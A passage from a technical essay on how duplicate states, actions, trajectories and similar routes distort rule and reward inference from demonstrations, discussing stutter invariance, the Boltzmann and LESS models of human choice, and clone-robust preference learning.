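| none, red, none, red | left, right, left | no | no | yes |
| none | right, left, right | yes | no | no |
| none, yellow, none | right, right, left | yes | yes | no |
| none, yellow | right, right, right | yes | yes | yes |

If we add up the weights, the sizes are still 3/8 for A, 2/8 for B and 4/8 for C. If we count the six classes equally, the sizes become 3/6, 2/6 and 3/6. A and C tie because two of C's four trajectories have merged and none of A's have.

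Small changes to the labelling break the tie. If we leave out the label of the start cell, "left, left, left" is red throughout, while "right, left, left" starts with no colour, so the two no longer merge and C has four of the seven classes. If we instead paint cell 2 blue, all eight trajectories have different merged labels, and C is again larger than A, although none of the three specifications mentions blue.

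The classes have to be the same for every specification. If they were based only on the labels that each specification mentions, A would come out smaller than B. With red as the only label, one of the four classes avoids red, so A has size 1/4. With yellow as the only label, two of the three classes reach yellow, so B has size 2/3. No base measure can give these sizes, because B lies inside A in the corridor.

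### Formulas that ignore repetition

In *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance*, Merz (2026) calls two infinite sequences stutter equivalent if they differ only in finite repetitions of an element. For example, repeating "a, b, b, c, c, c, a" forever is equivalent to repeating "a, a, a, a, b, c" forever, because both reduce to a, b, c, a, b, c and so on.

An LTL formula without "next" has the same truth value on two such sequences, because "always", "eventually" and "until" depend on the order of the labels but not on how long each one lasts. Peled and Wilke proved the converse in *Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator* (1997), showing that any LTL property unaffected by repetition has a formula without "next". Merz gives computer-checked proofs of both results.

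A formula that contains "next" can still be unaffected by repeated steps. *Events in Linear-Time Properties* describes the opposite belief as a common misconception. For example, "at some point the agent is off red and at the next step it is on red" means the same as "at some point the agent is off red and later it is on red". But "whenever p holds, q holds at the next step" allows "p, q" and not "p, p, q", so merging repeated steps can change whether it holds (own examples).

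Merging repeated labels does not stop the frame rate from affecting a uniform count. Giving each merged class the total weight of its members leaves the sizes unchanged, and counting the classes equally makes the problem worse. With ten frames, a demonstration with the upright cup favoured "always upright" over "always upright or empty" by 58 to 1, and counting each merged sequence once raises this to 153 to 1 (own calculation). Each extra frame allows another change of label, and a sequence that changes at every frame counts as much as one that never changes.

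Limiting the number of changes solves the problem. If we count only sequences with at most two changes, the factor is 3.5 to 1 for any recording of three or more frames (own calculation). But someone has to choose the limit, just as someone had to estimate how quickly labels switch in the model with persistent labels.

### Merging states too early

State abstraction groups states instead of whole trajectories. It makes a large world manageable, but it can also make impossible behaviour look possible.

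Suppose a learner treats the corridor's two uncoloured cells as a single state. Going from red to yellow takes three moves in the real corridor but only two in this simplified one, because the single uncoloured state is next to both red and yellow. The simplified corridor allows 17 label sequences over three moves instead of 8. A contains 8 of them, B contains 9 and C contains 10, so A ("never red") is now the smallest, as it was in the raw count (own calculation).

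Grouping states is safe if every state in a group has the same chances of leading to each of the other groups. Cells 1 and 2 don't have the same chances, because one is next to red and the other is next to yellow. A learner can avoid the error by working out which trajectories the real world allows before merging them.

### One action listed twice

The list of actions can also contain duplicates. Suppose the agent in the corridor has a remote control with one button for left and two for right. There are 27 sequences of three button presses. A contains 16 of them, B contains 12 and C contains 13. A was smaller than C without the extra button but is larger with it, although nothing in the corridor has changed.

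A draught that pushes the agent right a third of the time gives the same sizes. With a third button for right, the sizes out of 64 are 45, 36 and 34, which makes C the smallest (own calculations). A random-action probability therefore depends on how an engineer designed the controls. Counting each direction once, however many buttons it has, restores the original sizes.

*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) studied this problem in agents trained to earn rewards while keeping their actions varied. The agent had to cross four rooms from the bottom right to the top left, and its list of actions contained many copies of "right". With 35 copies and one each of the other three directions, an agent choosing at random from the list goes right 92% of the time (own calculation). As the number of copies grew, the standard agent stopped reaching the goal.

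Their solution is to reward variety in the next state instead of in the action. To find out which actions have the same effect, they train a model to guess the action from the states before and after it. In a deterministic world, this amounts to merging all actions that lead to the same state. With this change, the agent reached the goal.

The same method also merges actions that people wouldn't normally call copies. In the corner of a grid, two of the four moves run into a wall, so an agent that chooses moves at random stays where it is half of the time. If the learner instead gives the three possible outcomes equal weight, the figure is a third (own example). Either figure can be right, depending on whether having no particular aim means choosing evenly among moves or among outcomes.

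### Similar routes in models of human choice

Exact duplicates are easy to find, but most routes are similar rather than identical. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) examines how this similarity affects the Boltzmann model of human behaviour. In that model, as in Scobee and Sastry's model of nominal behaviour, probability grows exponentially with reward.

Suppose there are two equally good ways round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. If we add two more routes on the right that are almost the same as the existing one there, each of the four routes gets a probability of 0.25, so the model predicts that people will go left half as often as before.

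The prediction follows from an assumption known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Duncan Luce introduced into the theory of choice in 1959. It states that the relative probability of two options does not depend on what else is available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows how this leads to the exponential. Let ψ(d) be how many times more likely an agent is to choose one action than another that is worth d less. With three actions, comparing the first with the second and the second with the third must give the same result as comparing the first with the third, so

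ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

If better actions are always more likely, ψ has to be an exponential function.

Pitis considers the assumption reasonable for options that are really distinct, but not for near-copies. If a language model chooses among ten paraphrases of one answer and one different answer, all equally good, the paraphrases together get 91% of the probability. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" should not make people less likely to choose "dog".

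The choice of what to count affects rule inference. If someone goes left, counting the four routes equally favours the rule "pass on the left" over no rule by 4 to 1. If someone goes right, it favours "pass on the right" by only 1.33 to 1. Counting the two sides equally gives 2 to 1 in both cases. After five demonstrations on the left, the odds are 1,024 to 1 counting routes equally and 32 to 1 counting sides equally (own calculation).

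### A correction for similarity

Bobu and colleagues started from the attribute rule of Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*. Under this rule, a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. Bobu and colleagues treat a trajectory's features, such as its length and its distance from an obstacle, as its attribute. Each distinct set of features counts once, and the rule splits its probability equally among the trajectories that share it. When all rewards are equal, each class of trajectories with the same features therefore has the same probability.

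Two real trajectories almost never have exactly the same features, so the final model, LESS, uses degrees of similarity:

p(x) ∝ exp(R(x)) / d(x),

where R(x) is the reward of trajectory x and d(x) is its total similarity to all the available trajectories. If similarity is 1 for identical features and 0 otherwise, d(x) is the number of trajectories in x's class. In practice, similarity falls off gradually with distance, following a bell curve whose width is called the bandwidth.

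To test the model on people, the researchers ran an online study with 80 participants. One group saw a grid with an obstacle and two equally long routes, one on each side. The other group saw the same grid with two extra routes on the right. A further route, straight through the obstacle, served as an attention check, which three participants failed.

In the first group, 47.5% went left. Given this figure, which accounts for any preference between the sides, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

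The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The test treats the 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Also allowing for chance variation in the first group gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the Boltzmann model (own calculation). The researchers set the similarities by hand for this test, treating the three routes on the right as full duplicates, so the test did not assess the bell curve.

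People may also partly merge similar options. Pitis recommends a model called nested logit, which first chooses a group of options and then a member of the group. If a group has k equally good members, its weight is multiplied by k to the power r, where r depends on the model's settings. The model counts every option separately when r is 1 and counts each group once when r is 0. The study's results correspond to an r of about 0.26, which means the three routes on the right together attracted people about as much as 1.3 separate routes would. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.1, which includes both 0 and 1 (own derivation and calculation).

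### What the correction does for a learner

Bobu and colleagues then tested whether a robot using LESS would learn people's preferences better. In simulations on a grid with two objects, they generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, using eight preferences about how close to go to the objects. The robot did best when its model of human choice matched the one that had produced the demonstrations. LESS is therefore an improvement only if people choose roughly as it describes.

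The simulations also showed that the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from one with few. This matches the example with the two sides, where the model gave odds of 1.33 to 1 in the first case and 4 to 1 in the second.

In a third experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm through three tasks with a coffee mug, such as keeping it away from a laptop. An arm with seven joints has too many possible movements to list, so the learner compared each demonstration with a random sample of movements. If the sample happens to contain many movements like the demonstration, the Boltzmann model treats the demonstration as less informative. The researchers drew ten samples of each size and measured how much the conclusions varied from sample to sample.

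On the laptop task, with one demonstration at a time, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model for samples of 10, 30 and 100 movements, but there was no significant difference for 300 or 1,000. When the learner used all 12 people's demonstrations together, the Boltzmann model was more consistent for the smallest samples. Bobu and colleagues suggest that, in this case, a few unusual demonstrations dominate the Boltzmann model's conclusions, whatever the sample. The experiment had no known right answer, so it couldn't test whether the more consistent conclusions were correct.

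### Who decides what is similar?

In LESS, an engineer chooses the features, and the choice matters even for features that do not affect the reward. For example, people may see all routes to the right of an obstacle as alike even if they do not care which side they take. Bobu and colleagues tested the effect of missing features by generating demonstrations with two extra features unknown to the robot, the average horizontal and vertical position of the route. LESS still did better than the Boltzmann model. The researchers point out that if a hidden feature made every option look different to people, people's behaviour would approach the Boltzmann model and LESS's correction for similarity could do harm.

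The correction also depends on the bandwidth. It cancels out if the bandwidth is very large, because all trajectories are then equally similar, or very small, because each trajectory in a sample is then similar only to itself. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth that best fits the sample's density. Their formula, as printed, also compares each trajectory with itself, which always favours the smallest possible bandwidth, so it is better to leave that comparison out (own observations).

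Gradual similarity also gives extra weight to routes at the edge of the available space, because they have neighbours on only one side. If five equally good routes lie side by side, and each is fully similar only to itself and its immediate neighbours, the two outer routes get 25% of the probability each and the three inner ones about 17% each (own example). If the outer routes run along the walls, the rule "keep away from the walls" has size 0.5, instead of the 0.6 it would have with equal weights, so each demonstration that follows the rule supports it slightly more.

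*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) deals with the same choices in training language models from human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers and a program fits a reward function to their preferences. The paper proves that near-copies of an answer can change the rewards the standard method learns. Its alternative method weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A new near-copy then takes weight mostly from the answer it resembles.

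An experiment compared the standard and weighted methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated readers who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic to which the standard method gave the highest reward from romance to art, while the weighted method's rewards stayed roughly the same.

The weights depend on what counts as a possible answer. In one of the paper's illustrations, three answers lie at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square, and the third has a weight of 0.375. If the space of possible answers is instead a square twice as wide with the same corner at (0, 0), the third answer's weight rises to 0.72 (own calculation).

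Another option is to leave the judgement to the people whose preferences the robot is learning. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show people three trajectories at a time and ask which two are most similar. They use the answers to learn which features of behaviour people notice, and then use those features to learn different people's preferences on different tasks. LESS could use similarities learned this way. These similarities would reflect the judgements of the people asked, and another group might count a different set of routes as one.

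### Tasks that behaviour cannot tell apart

Duplicates also occur among the candidate tasks. Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent in a given world if an ideal agent would choose each action with the same probability under both, in every place and after every feasible label history. The machines' only differences may be on histories that cannot occur, as with Roy and Huang's taxi formulas.

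Machines can also be equivalent when the difference is easy to see. In one of their examples, a robot must stack blocks in arrangement a and then in arrangement b, without passing through arrangement d. If it succeeds, it earns a point at every later step. If it passes through d, it gets one small reward and nothing more. In both cases, the robot's later actions don't affect its reward, so in the model it acts at random. An observer who sees only those later actions cannot tell whether it succeeded. Given the robot's action probabilities for histories of up to eight labels, the program found more than 1,000 four-state machines that fitted, and one with only three states. Three states are enough because the machine does not need to distinguish success from failure once either has happened (own interpretation).

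When a task ignores how long each stage lasts, the learner can merge repeated labels. Shehab and colleagues tried this on a task in which an agent patrols four rooms in order. Before merging, 168,341 pairs of histories had to lead to different states. After merging, only 7,264 did, and the program recovered the same machine. Merging is safe only if the real task ignores duration, so it would fail for a rule such as "stay in the first room for two steps".

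*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* removes the assumption that the learner is given the labels. The learner has to infer which states share a label as well as how the reward machine responds to each label, and two different groupings of states can explain the same behaviour equally well.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) covers machines whose rewards are partly random and proves that two such machines lead to the same optimal behaviour if their rewards are equal on average. For example, an agent that maximises its expected reward treats a guaranteed point the same as an even chance of two points or none (own example).

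Equivalent descriptions can distort the prior in the same way that similar routes distort the likelihood. If a learner gives every machine the same prior probability, a task with 1,000 equivalent machines starts with 1,000 times the probability of a task with one. In the corridor, "reach yellow" and "reach yellow and never red" allow the same feasible trajectories. Suppose the learner gives equal priors to these two formulas and to two others, "never red" and "finish on a coloured cell", and uses feasible counts. After one demonstration of "right, right, right", the two equivalent formulas have a combined probability of 63%, or 46% if the learner counts them as one task (own calculation).
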